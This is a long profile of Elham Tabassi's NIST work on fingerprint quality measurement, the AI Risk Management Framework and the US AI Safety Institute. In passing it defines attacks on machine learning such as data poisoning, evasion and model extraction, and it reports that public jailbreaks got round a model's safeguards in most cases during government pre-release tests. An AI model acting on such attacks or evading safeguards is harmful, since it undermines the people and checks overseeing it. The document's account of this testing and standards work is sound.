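# Elham Tabassi's work on AI measurement, standards and risk management

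## From fingerprint quality to an AI programme at NIST, 1999 to 2020

Elham Tabassi is an electrical engineer who worked from 1999 to early 2025 at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. Her best-known work there is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance that NIST published in January 2023. She grew up in Iran, earned her first degree in electrical engineering at Sharif University of Technology and moved to the United States in 1994 for graduate study, as TIME reported in a 2023 profile. According to her staff biography at the Brookings Institution, she started at NIST as a bench scientist and later became chief of staff of its Information Technology Laboratory, then the laboratory's associate director for emerging technologies. She led the creation of NIST's AI Innovation Lab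 in 2018 and finished as chief AI advisor. In February 2024 she also became chief technology officer of the US AI Safety Institute, which was set up at NIST to test advanced AI. Since March 2025 she has directed the AI and Emerging Technology Initiative at Brookings, a think tank in Washington.

Tabassi's approach to AI, which she had already used for years on fingerprints, has been to get people to agree on how to measure a system before building standards and governance on those measurements.

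### Measurement and standards at NIST

NIST cannot regulate companies. In a 2019 news release, which ComplexDiscovery reposted, it describes itself as a "nonregulatory agency" whose task is to advance measurement science, standards and technology. Congress has given other agencies the power to write and enforce rules for industry. A company that ignores NIST's advice normally breaks no law, so NIST's influence depends on other people choosing to use its methods.

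Measurement science, also called metrology, is the study of how to define a quantity, measure it repeatably and state the uncertainty of the result. A repeatable measurement can still be wrong, as when a bathroom scale always reads five kilos too heavy. A test also needs validity, meaning that it measures what people say it measures and predicts what will happen outside the test.

A good method can become a voluntary consensus standard, which is a technical document that interested parties agree on in a standards body and that nobody must follow unless a law or contract requires it. According to NIST's 2024 plan for AI standards, researchers usually do the groundwork first, then a committee negotiates the standard, and then somebody builds tools that help people apply it. The private sector leads this system, and the US government is only one participant. Internationally, national standards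 bodies send experts to the technical committees of ISO and IEC, two organisations that publish many of their information technology standards jointly.

### Quality as a prediction

A fingerprint matcher scores the similarity of two prints, and the system accepts them as coming from the same finger if the score passes a threshold. NIST had been testing commercial matchers under its Patriot Act mandate and found that their accuracy varied widely, partly with image quality. Tabassi's work on the problem grew out of the question of why the technology fails for a small share of people, according to Biometric Update's *EAB tackles future of fingerprint biometrics image quality assessment*.

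Earlier researchers had mostly checked their quality measures by eye, asking whether the images with high scores looked good. In *Fingerprint Image Quality*, Tabassi, Wilson and Watson (2004) proposed defining quality as a prediction of how well a matcher will perform on an image. The prediction is made before any matching takes place and does not depend on a person's opinion of the image.

That definition needs a number for "doing well". A raw score will not serve, because each vendor uses its own scale: in the 2004 tests the acceptance threshold was 0.24 for one system and 2,700 for another. Tabassi and colleagues therefore used a normalised match score. They took the score of a print against another print of the same finger (the genuine score), subtracted the mean of its scores against other people's prints (the impostor scores), and divided by the standard deviation of those impostor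 scores:

normalised score = (genuine score − mean impostor score) ÷ standard deviation of impostor scores

As an invented example, suppose a clear print has a genuine score of 80, and its impostor scores have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. Its normalised score is (80 − 20) ÷ 10 = 6, which means the true match scores six standard deviations above the average impostor. A smudged print with a genuine score of 35 and the same impostor scores has a normalised score of (35 − 20) ÷ 10 = 1.5. If impostor scores followed a bell curve, about one impostor in fifteen would score higher than the true match. Real scores do not follow the curve that neatly, but the risk of confusion is the same.

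The normalised score depends on two prints and a matcher, but a border officer has one image and wants an answer at once, so the team had to predict the score from that image alone. Their software divided the image into blocks, flagged those with low contrast, unclear ridge direction or sharp curvature, and located the minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. From this it computed eleven features, such as the share of the print in each quality zone and the number of minutiae above each level of reliability. The software found 182 minutiae in one poor print and 57 in a clear one, so a raw count would have ranked the poor print higher. But 28 of the minutiae in the clear print had a reliability of 0.9 or better, while all those in the poor print were below 0.5.

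No single feature predicted the score well. The strongest rank correlation, in the dataset and matcher the team examined most closely, was 0.391. Several kinds of regression also failed, none explaining more than 30% of the variation. The team then stopped trying to predict the exact score and used a small neural network to assign each image to one of five bands, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). They set the boundaries by inspection and called five bands a compromise, because a matcher very sensitive to quality would need eight to ten levels and an insensitive one would need only three.

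If the labels had come from one vendor's scores, the network might have learned the peculiarities of that vendor's matcher, so the team kept only prints that three different matchers put in the same band. A low score for a pair of prints also does not show which print is bad. The team therefore trained the network once with equal weights, used its predictions to guess the worse print in each pair, and trained it again with the weight on that print.

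They tested the result on 14 matching systems and 20 datasets. The table gives some results for right index fingers from US border posts, a dataset the team had kept out of training. Each system used one threshold throughout. System F was a commercial product, VTB was NIST's own matcher, and the vendor of system E is not public.

| Measure | 1 (excellent) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (poor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
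| True matches accepted, system F | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| True matches accepted, VTB | 98.9% | 97.2% | 91.8% | 71.4% | 43.5% |
| True matches accepted, system E | 98.8% | 93.5% | 74.9% | 40.3% | 19.4% |
| Strangers accepted, system F | 0.37% | 0.83% | 1.31% | 2.16% | 4.77% |
| Strangers accepted, VTB | 1.90% | 1.38% | 0.85% | 0.39% | 0.20% |

The top three rows are good evidence of validity. Quality predicted how often a matcher would recognise the right person, both on new data and for system E, whose scores had not been used to create the labels. The bottom two rows are less consistent. Poor prints produced more false matches with system F and fewer with VTB, and there was no pattern for five other systems. Tabassi and colleagues concluded that their measure generalised "very well", which is true for missed matches but not for false ones. The figures for the worst prints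 rest on few cases, since only 108 of the 6,000 prints were in level 5. Even among excellent prints, about 0.4% of true matches failed, which the team attributed to causes other than image quality.

### From NFIQ to an international standard

NIST released the software, called NFIQ, and official rules soon began to use its scores. In slides about the method, Tabassi quoted the specification for federal employees' identity cards, which required staff to recapture the prints up to three more times if the index fingers and thumbs did not all score 1, 2 or 3. Suppliers of equipment for those cards now had to consider the score, even though NIST had imposed nothing on scanner makers.

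Work on a successor began in 2011, with German partners that included the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Criminal Police Office. *NFIQ 2* (Tabassi, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) describes the result, which replaces the five levels with a score from 0 to 100, where 100 is best. The team implemented 155 features from the research literature and cut them to fourteen by dropping those that were slow, redundant or weak predictors. One of the fourteen, the orientation certainty level, measures how strongly the changes in brightness within a block align in one direction. It is 1 − λmin/λmax, where λmin and λmax are the spread of those changes along their weakest and strongest directions. Clean parallel ridges give a value near 1, and a smear with no clear direction gives a value near 0.

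The software then turns the features into a score with a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. The team trained 100 trees on 6,629 images from two classes at opposite extremes of utility. The high-utility class held prints that had the original NFIQ's best grade and also scored near the top for every participating matcher. The low-utility class held prints that had the original NFIQ's worst grade and whose genuine scores were too low to pass a strict threshold. The NFIQ 2 score is the forest's estimated probability that an image belongs to the high-utility class, multiplied by 100, so a score of 70 does not mean a 70% chance of a correct match. Because the team chose the classes partly by using the original NFIQ, any weakness in that measure could have carried over to NFIQ 2.

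The same report gives the committee's terms for quality. Character describes the finger itself (a scarred finger has poor character), fidelity is how closely the image resembles the finger, and utility is how much the image is expected to contribute to the system's performance. NFIQ 2 predicts utility, but only for flat prints at 500 pixels per inch from optical scanners or inked cards. The developers tell users not to apply it to other resolutions or to capacitive sensors. A low score does not show whether the scanner, the operator or the skin is at fault. Tabassi (2021), in *The push towards zero error biometrics*, noted that useful feedback is possible only when the cause of poor quality is known.

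In 2010, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on biometrics, of which Tabassi was a member, issued a technical report on finger image quality. It later turned the report into a full international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality* (2017). The standard specifies the same fourteen quality components that NFIQ 2 uses and designates the NFIQ 2 code as the reference implementation, against which others can compare their own. It also sets conformance tests, so that a score of 40 should mean the same thing everywhere. The second edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality* (2024), keeps NFIQ 2 as the reference implementation and adds a new test set.

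Tabassi and colleagues, who developed NFIQ, write that it is part of every large-scale biometric deployment in the world, and name the US border system, the European visa database, Interpol and India's national identity authority. These examples don't establish "every", but use in such large systems is unusual success for a voluntary measure.

### The start of the AI programme

By 2018 advances in deep learning had prompted companies and governments to publish principles for ethical, responsible and trustworthy AI. NIST held an internal competition to decide what its programme should be. Tabassi told TIME that she had proposed "to go from principles to practice" by working out the building blocks of those principles. This is her own account, given about five years later, but it fits the programme's early research, which dealt with two concrete problems, security and bias.

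A White House executive order of February 2019 led NIST to draw up a plan for the government's part in AI standards. Tabassi, Carnahan and colleagues delivered it that August as *U.S. Leadership in AI*, after more than 40 organisations had commented on a draft. They urged federal agencies to commit to long-term work on AI standards, build up their own expertise and coordination, and fund research on how to make AI systems trustworthy, according to the abstract in AI Standards Hub's *U.S. leadership in AI*. NIST says on its page about the plan that people still had to decide whether there was "enough scientific and technical basis" for some of the provisions that everyone agreed AI standards should contain. The demand for AI standards had come before the methods, whereas the fingerprint method had existed for thirteen years before it became an international standard.

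Two months later, Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) released *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a smaller document meant to give researchers a common language for deliberate attacks on machine learning systems. Her four co-authors worked at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The team reviewed more than a dozen surveys of the field and sorted the terms into attacks, defences and consequences. In a poisoning attack, for instance, someone tampers with the training data, while in an evasion attack someone alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. An attacker may also query a model repeatedly to copy it, or to find out whether a certain person's records were in its training data.

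Earlier surveys had treated consequences as part of the attacker's intent. Tabassi and colleagues made them a separate heading, because the damage also depends on the defences and may not be what the attacker wanted. Their three headings follow NIST's general guide to risk assessment, which covers threats, vulnerabilities and impacts. They did not estimate how likely or severe any attack was, since they expected that to depend heavily on where a system was used. They also left out accidental faults such as biased data. The document never got past the draft stage, and NIST withdrew it in March 2023 in favour of a new taxonomy by other authors, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

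### What carried over from biometrics

Tabassi's teams approached this early AI work in several of the same ways as they had the fingerprint work. They defined a term before trying to measure it. They tied the definition to use, so that an image is good for a matcher and an attack is serious in a particular application. They invited companies and foreign agencies to take part, or at least to comment, and made the results public.

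The comparison breaks down because fingerprint matching has a right answer. Two fingerprints either come from the same finger or they do not, and a careful examiner can find out which. The records can still be wrong. If a database lists one person as two, some genuine scores are counted as impostor scores. Correcting the records cut one of the 2004 datasets from 6,000 people to 5,888. This was possible because there was a true answer to check the records against, and every later step, from the normalised score to the random forest, relied on that answer.

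Fairness often has no such fact to check it against. If a system approves loans for two groups of people who repay at different rates, one person may call it fair if it approves the same share of each group, and another if it makes mistakes equally often in each. In general it cannot do both, and more data will not settle which definition is right. Safety has a similar difficulty, because people must first decide which harms count and how much of each they will accept. Tabassi raised the point in the interview with TIME: "if we say AI safety or accountable AI, what does it really mean?" Her team could define fingerprint quality and then check the definition against millions of comparisons, but defining such terms for AI requires agreement among people who want different things.

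## Making the AI Risk Management Framework, 2021 to 2023, and its later use

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, directed NIST to write a framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST started in July 2021, according to FedScoop's *NIST targeting early 2023 launch of new AI risk management framework*. It issued a formal request for information, then a concept paper in December 2021, a first draft in March 2022 and a second in August. It also held three workshops. According to NIST's programme, Tabassi opened the second day of the March 2022 workshop, before a panel on risk culture with speakers from Microsoft, Wells Fargo and Accenture.

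Tabassi led the work, and NIST's catalogue lists her as the author of version 1.0, which the agency released on 26 January 2023. More than 240 organisations contributed to the framework over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, an overview on the agency's AI resource site. NIST was still revising the wording in September 2022, when the draft described a trustworthy system as one in which "bias is managed". In version 1.0, NIST changed this to "harmful bias managed" and explained that bias is not always a bad thing.

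### Risk and trustworthiness

The finished document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), defines risk as a combined measure of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. Those consequences may affect individuals, groups, organisations, society or the planet, and some may be good. NIST gives no formula for combining the two, so some users may multiply them while others may sort them into high, medium and low.

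The seven trustworthiness characteristics describe what a system should be like:

- Valid and reliable: it meets the needs of its intended use, and goes on doing so for a given time under given conditions.
- Safe: under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it keeps out unauthorised users, and it withstands unexpected events or fails gracefully.
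- Accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for the results.
- Explainable and interpretable: people can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means for its purpose.
- Privacy-enhanced: it protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over facts about themselves.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: its makers and users deal with discrimination, whether it comes from institutions, from data or from the people who read the outputs.

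NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, because a system that does not work is not trustworthy, however well it protects privacy. These characteristics can conflict. A model that is easy to interpret may predict less accurately than an opaque one. Techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and the loss may affect one group more than another. Analysts can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but NIST writes that such analyses "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". That depends on the values of the people involved, and NIST asks only that they decide openly and give their reasons.

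### The four functions

In the second half of the document, NIST sorts what an organisation should do into four functions. Govern covers responsibilities, policies and culture, and applies across the other three. Map means working out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure means testing and tracking the risks found during mapping. Manage means deciding what to do about those risks, then monitoring the system in use.

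The functions are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of which describe results. One is "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." An organisation can satisfy it with almost any tolerance, provided it writes the tolerance down. NIST says that the list is not a checklist and that users may pick the parts that suit their resources.

A companion playbook suggests actions for reaching each result, and these are also optional. Profiles adapt the framework to a setting, so a hiring profile, for example, would apply the functions to recruitment software. An organisation can also write one profile of its current practice and another of its target, then plan how to move from the first to the second.

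### A loan model taken through the framework

Suppose a lender wants a model to screen 10,000 loan applications a year, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. All the figures in this example are invented.

Under the govern function, the lender makes one executive responsible for the model and requires that the model's refusal rates for creditworthy people differ between the groups by no more than five percentage points.

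Under the framework's map function, staff write down the model's purpose and the people it could hurt. Applicants never operate the model, but the staff estimate that each one wrongly refused pays another lender $500 more in interest. The staff expect 7,200 of group A's applicants and 1,600 of group B's to be creditworthy.

Under the measure function, they run the model on 2,000 past borrowers who repaid, 1,600 from group A and 400 from group B. It would have refused 80 (5%) of group A and 60 (15%) of group B. The margins of error are about 1.1 and 3.5 percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap. However, the test cannot include creditworthy people the lender turned away, because the lender only knows whether the people it accepted repaid.

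A further test on past defaulters shows that the model would accept a quarter of them. Over a year, it would wrongly refuse 600 people and wrongly accept 300. It would decide 91% of applications correctly, but that figure doesn't show the gap between the groups.

The staff can now calculate that a creditworthy applicant faces an expected loss of 5% × $500 = $25 in group A and 15% × $500 = $75 in group B. But the total loss is higher in group A, where the model wrongly refuses 360 people ($180,000), than in group B, where it wrongly refuses 240 ($120,000). Both calculations fit NIST's definition of risk, and the lender has to decide whether the expected loss per applicant or the total loss matters more.

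Under the manage function, the lender could drop the model, send refusals to a loan officer, or lower the score every applicant needs. It tests the lower score.

| Yearly result | Original cut-off | Lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy people refused, group A | 360 (5%) | 216 (3%) |
| Creditworthy people refused, group B | 240 (15%) | 128 (8%) |
| Loans to people who default | 300 | 600 |
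| Correct decisions overall | 91.0% | 90.6% |

The lower cut-off reduces the gap to five points, just inside the limit. With it, the lender approves 256 more creditworthy people but also makes 300 more bad loans. Because the sample is small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about two to eight points, so it may still exceed the limit. If the lender goes ahead, it should record the remaining risk, give applicants a way to appeal, keep checking both rates and keep a way to switch the model off.

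A second lender with a limit of ten points could have kept the original cut-off, and both could truthfully say they had followed the AI RMF. NIST writes that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and that organisations should follow the limits in existing law and sector rules and define reasonable ones where there are none. NIST also says work on a system should stop when severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, but the organisation still judges whether its system has reached that point.

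### What Tabassi told Congress

Tabassi explained the approach to House subcommittees twice, four months before the release and nine months after it. In the first written statement, *Trustworthy AI*, Tabassi warned that "accuracy measures alone will not provide enough information" to decide whether to deploy a system. Tabassi wrote that people must also weigh accuracy against possible harm in the particular use, and that "the tolerance for error drops as the potential impacts of risk rise". The 91% in the loan example is therefore not enough to decide whether to deploy that system.

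She also argued that AI systems are sociotechnical, meaning that their behaviour depends on the people and organisations around them as well as on the software. She said efforts against bias had concentrated on datasets and algorithms and had overlooked human and institutional causes. For example, a lender with perfectly balanced data could still treat people unfairly if loan officers overruled the model more often for one group. Eddie Bernice Johnson, who chaired the full committee and had led the 2020 act, wrote in the hearing record published by the U.S. House of Representatives that the solution to bias "is not a purely technical one".

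Tabassi announced a project to test NIST's ideas on bias by building a proof of concept for credit underwriting, with hiring and school admissions as possible later cases. A year later, her account of the agency's bias research did not mention the project.

Tabassi argued that an open process produces voluntary guidance that people trust and therefore adopt. In October 2023, she said in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* that the framework had been "exceptionally well-received" and that public and private bodies in the United States and abroad were adopting it or building it into their own practices. She was describing her own agency's product, though, and an organisation can adopt a framework without making its systems any safer.

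She was more modest about measurement, telling both hearings that each of the seven characteristics needs its own set of measures and that NIST was doing only a small part of the research required. In her second statement, she also called that part "vital".

### The generative AI profile and state laws

The framework came out two months after ChatGPT, and its drafters had been thinking mostly of systems that predict or classify. In June 2023 NIST set up a working group on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. About 1,000 volunteers joined, according to Tabassi. They worked on testing before release, tracing where digital content comes from, disclosing incidents, and governance.

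NIST published the framework's generative AI profile on 26 July 2024, after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for it. The profile covers 12 risks and suggests more than 200 voluntary actions. The risks include confabulation (confident false statements), easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons, damage to the integrity of public information, and environmental impact. The profile made the framework much more specific about what can go wrong.

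Colorado and Texas have since given companies a legal reason to follow NIST's guidance, though neither state made the AI RMF compulsory. Colorado's 2024 AI law, in its original form, offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and complied with the AI RMF or a comparable framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has a similar defence for companies that discover a violation themselves and substantially comply with the generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

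### Objections to the framework

Much of the case against the AI RMF appears in NIST's own text. NIST concedes that using the voluntary framework will not by itself "provide the appropriate incentives". A company that profits from a harmful system can ignore the framework or adopt only the easy parts. The reply is that NIST cannot compel anyone, but other bodies can attach consequences to its work, as the rules for federal identity cards did with fingerprint quality. The state laws partly support this. Sector regulators can also act on their own authority. The federal bank regulator OCC (2026) has given examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions.

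These legal defences make the lack of thresholds more important. If a company can defend itself by showing that it followed the framework, and the framework sets no limit on harm, the company may need to show little more than good records. Either of the two lenders above could produce them. NIST argues that acceptable risk depends on context, which is convincing for a document that covers every industry. A limit on wrongful loan refusals would mean nothing for software that recommends films. The argument is much less convincing for a profile of a single use, where a numerical limit could make sense, but NIST does not require profiles to include one.

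The objection that the measures are immature is harder to answer. NIST lists the lack of consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods" as a problem. It adds that people can oversimplify or game measures, and that laboratory results may not hold in real use. Charles Isbell, then dean of computing at Georgia Tech, gave an example at the 2022 hearing. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, he said that tools meant to predict whether someone will commit another crime instead predict whether that person will be arrested and convicted again. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, such a tool can score well on its test and still be wrong about who will commit another crime.

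In the framework, NIST has users document the risks they cannot measure, which is honest but does not protect anyone from those risks. The agency has also continued to build tests. In July 2026 it announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Developers will find it harder to train for the test if they cannot see the data beforehand. But a lender still won't be able to learn from a model's grade how many creditworthy people its own system turns away.

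The weakest part of the case for the AI RMF is the evidence that it reduces harm. In 2023 NIST wrote that it would evaluate the framework's effectiveness in future work, including ways to measure improvements in trustworthiness. In June 2026 the agency's main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, listed drafts, companion documents and profiles but no such evaluation. Counting adopters would not show whether the framework reduces harm, because careful companies are probably more likely to adopt it. A useful study would compare error rates or incidents before and after adoption, and over the same period at similar organisations that did not adopt it.

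Tabassi cited a 2010 NIST study of the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running voluntary programme of tests for search technology. The study estimated that without the conference, Americans would have spent 3.5 billion more hours using search engines between 1999 and 2009. She gave no comparable estimate for the AI RMF.

### The order to revise it

NIST had planned to review the AI RMF with formal public input by 2028. Before then, in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST explains this in a notice above its online *Executive Summary* (2023).

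The order would remove less from the body of version 1.0 than its wording suggests. The words "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in either of the two main parts. Diversity does, most plainly in a category under the govern function that prioritizes "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes". The closest match for climate is a subcategory on the environmental impact of training and managing models. The generative AI profile would lose more if NIST applied the order there too, because information integrity and environmental impact are two of its 12 risks.

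A bigger uncertainty is how NIST will treat fairness. The order, as NIST summarises it, does not mention the fairness characteristic or the subcategory that has users evaluate bias. If NIST keeps both, the lender in the example would still compare its two error rates, but if NIST reads the order broadly and cuts them, a lender could follow the whole framework without finding the gap between those rates.

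NIST does not appear to have finished the revision by early December 2026. In August its notice still described a revised version as "in progress". NIST's AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), which uses the Trump administration's new term for AI, still listed the AI RMF after an update on 30 September 2026. Meanwhile, NIST released a concept note in April for a profile on critical infrastructure. In November it published a report on a workshop about managing AI incidents. More than 400 people had attended the workshop, which also followed from the Action Plan, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

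Tabassi had left NIST before the order came. She had defended the AI RMF in Congress on the basis of its open process, in which anyone could comment on the drafts and read others' comments. The White House chose these deletions outside that process, so companies and foreign governments that trusted the framework because of how NIST made it have less reason to trust the next version.

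## The 2023 executive order and the US AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2025

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It gave NIST many new tasks, most of them due within 270 days. Tabassi, by then NIST's chief AI advisor, agreed in a January 2024 interview with the Associated Press that she had called this "an almost impossible deadline". She had just over a dozen people working on the tasks.

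### What the order asked of NIST

Much of the work the order assigned to NIST continued what the agency had already begun. NIST had to write generative AI companions to the AI RMF and to its secure software development guide, according to its *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It also had to survey ways of labelling and detecting AI-made content and plan how the United States would promote AI standards abroad.

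The newer part concerned dangerous capabilities. NIST had to start creating guidance and benchmarks for measuring how AI could cause harm, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. It also had to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The guidelines were mainly for developers of dual-use foundation models, the order's term for general-purpose models powerful enough to pose serious risks to security or public health.

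The order, published on govinfo, required companies developing such models to tell the government how they trained and protected them, and how the models performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until officials set another threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Before NIST's guidance was ready, companies had to report any tests they had run on certain dangers, such as whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop or could copy itself.

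The order required companies to report their test results but did not set a result that a model had to achieve. AP's interviewer thought developers would have to submit their models for government red-teaming, and asked whether NIST would choose the models. Tabassi said NIST would not do that and that its role was to help industry develop "technically sound, scientifically valid standards".

The order also required the Secretary of Homeland Security to build the AI RMF into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. The White House then had to coordinate steps towards making all or part of those guidelines mandatory, which could have made Tabassi's voluntary framework binding on some companies.

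### The institute and its leaders

Two days after the order, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would evaluate advanced models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content and give researchers places to test models. The department placed it at NIST to build on the agency's "long history of developing standards", according to Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023). NIST was also a practical choice because the order had already given it most of the institute's tasks.

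On 7 February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as director of the US AI Safety Institute and Tabassi as its chief technology officer. Kelly was a lawyer and White House economic adviser who had helped shape the order. She was to manage the institute and coordinate it with the rest of the government, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Tabassi was to lead the main technical programmes and shape research, guidance and evaluations, including evaluations of large language models.

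In April, Raimondo appointed Paul Christiano head of AI safety. Christiano had worked on AI alignment at OpenAI before founding a research organisation that tested models for dangerous abilities. His job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, especially tests for capabilities that could threaten national security. This work overlapped with Tabassi's responsibility for evaluations, and the published job descriptions don't show who had the final say on a test.

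It is unclear when Tabassi stopped being the institute's chief technology officer. Practical AI's podcast episode *The path towards trustworthy AI* (29 October 2024) introduced her only as NIST's chief AI advisor, and her Brookings-era biography at Lawfare also leaves out the institute. But she had held both posts at once, so these omissions prove little. Washington AI Network's write-up of a May 2024 interview with her, *NIST's Chief AI Advisor Elham Tabassi Discusses the U.S. Government's AI Efforts*, left out the institute post, although its podcast of the interview gave both titles. She may have kept the post until she left NIST in early 2025 or given it up earlier.

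### Her case for testing AI in use

In April 2024, Kevin Werbach asked Tabassi on his podcast *The Road to Accountable AI* where progress was most lacking. She answered "measurement and evaluations", but acknowledged that she might be biased because she worked at a measurement agency. She said that everybody wants safe AI, but the metrics and methods for measuring it do not exist yet.

She thought laboratory tests were still worth running because they give a baseline of what a system can do and where it fails, and in her experience they lead developers to improve. In Washington AI Network's *Tammy Haddad Interview with Elham Tabassi* (2024), recorded on 7 May, she recalled that the algorithms in NIST's first face recognition tests failed if a person was not looking straight at the camera. NIST measured the failure and developers later fixed it. She hoped for the same from NIST's new GenAI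 challenge, in which some teams submit programs that write text and others submit programs meant to distinguish it from human writing. When Haddad asked whether language models were making fewer false statements, Tabassi said NIST had not run that test yet.

She mainly argued that testing a model in isolation misses harms that come from the way people use it. She told Werbach that red-teaming helps, but described it as a kind of spot check. She also wanted field testing, in which the people who will use a system try it in its normal setting, and compared this to testing medicines. She conceded that nobody can test a general-purpose system in every use, and she had no solution to that problem.

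Tabassi expected the first guidelines to have gaps. NIST would run evaluations based on them, see what was missing and revise them. In the Haddad interview she said that the technology was changing much faster than evaluation, standards or policy could. Her answer was to work faster and accept imperfect results. This approach makes sense for research but is awkward for law, because a company cannot comply with a test that keeps changing. It also makes scores from different years hard to compare unless the testers keep some of the old tasks.

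She still thought that laws would need such standards. She told Haddad that legislators write that AI must be safe or non-discriminatory without explaining how anyone could check, and that without standards the courts would have to decide. Werbach pointed out that some tests of fairness contradict each other, and asked how much of this was really a scientific question. Tabassi repeated her point to Congress that bias also has human and institutional causes. This is a good reason to test more than the data, but it does not determine which definition of fairness to use. Later in the same interview she said that NIST makes no judgment on "how safe is safe", which is also its position in the AI RMF.

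### Guidance, field tests and standards

On 26 July 2024, 270 days after the order, NIST released final versions of the generative AI profile, the secure software guide and the plan for AI standards. The institute released its first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* the same day.

The misuse draft was for developers whose models might help someone build a weapon, attack computer networks or produce abusive images. It set out seven objectives, beginning with predicting how people might misuse a model and planning how to manage the risk. Developers should then protect the model from theft, measure the risk, and hold back release until they have dealt with it. After release they should watch for misuse and tell the public what they are doing. Like the AI RMF, the draft was voluntary and let developers set their own limits on risk. The institute published a revised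 draft in January 2025. Tabassi's post put her in charge of technical programmes, but this does not show that she wrote any of the draft.

ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which NIST launched in May 2024, was the closest match to her views. It tests an application in three stages. In model testing, evaluators check whether the application does what its developers claim. In red-teaming, people try to break its safeguards, and in field testing, people use it as they normally would. One pilot task was to discuss television programmes without revealing the plot, which let NIST try out its methods on information that would be harmless if leaked.

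Suppose, using invented figures, that a television assistant gives away a plot in 2% of its answers. It would score 98% in a model test of single questions. But if a viewer asks 30 questions and each answer carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one spoiler is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Field testing would also show whether viewers minded the spoilers, which neither percentage measures.

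Tabassi had described the same three kinds of testing on Werbach's podcast a month before the launch. But Reva Schwartz led ARIA, so the programme is evidence that NIST was acting on ideas Tabassi shared, not that she designed it.

Her part in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* is clearer, because NIST lists her among its authors. She had been going to standards meetings since 2005, and told Haddad that people used to roll their eyes at the subject. The plan sorts topics by how ready they are for standards. Terminology and ways of tracing digital content, for instance, were both urgent and ready, while explaining how a model reached its output needed more basic research first. Tabassi's work on fingerprints had followed the same order, with the science coming before the standard. Governments may not wait for standards, however. Tabassi noted that the EU had passed its AI Act before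 European standards bodies had written the specifications for checking compliance.

### Testing models before release

In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. It then worked with the UK AI Safety Institute to test one model from each company. The two institutes published results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and for OpenAI's o1 in December.

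The testers looked at biology, cybersecurity and software development. They also tested Claude's safeguards, and found that publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards) worked in most cases. The table compares some of the cybersecurity results with those of the best other model the same institute had tested.

| Model and test | Tasks solved | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
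| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US institute's public challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, UK institute's apprentice-level tasks | 36% | 29% |
| o1, US institute's public challenges | 45% | 35% |

Claude ranked ahead on the British tasks and slightly behind on the American ones, so its ranking depended on who had chosen the tasks. The o1 result is clearer, but there were only 40 challenges. o1 solved 18 and the best comparison model solved 14, which is not much evidence of a general difference in hacking ability. The tests also covered only the first two of ARIA's three stages, since nobody observed ordinary users or real attackers using the models. The institutes produced both reports, and any part Tabassi had in the tests is undocumented.

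### Money, grants and consent

NIST had few resources for the work the order required. AP's interviewer quoted a description of the agency as "notoriously underfunded and understaffed". Tabassi replied that NIST did not seem small when judged by its output, and that about 660 sets of public comments had helped to shape the AI RMF. She also told Haddad that the institute's consortium, which had about 270 members by May 2024, gave NIST extra capacity. Relying on outside help is a good answer for writing guidance, but a less convincing one for testing unreleased models, which takes specialist staff and computing power. Companies would also probably not want a consortium that included their competitors to do that testing.

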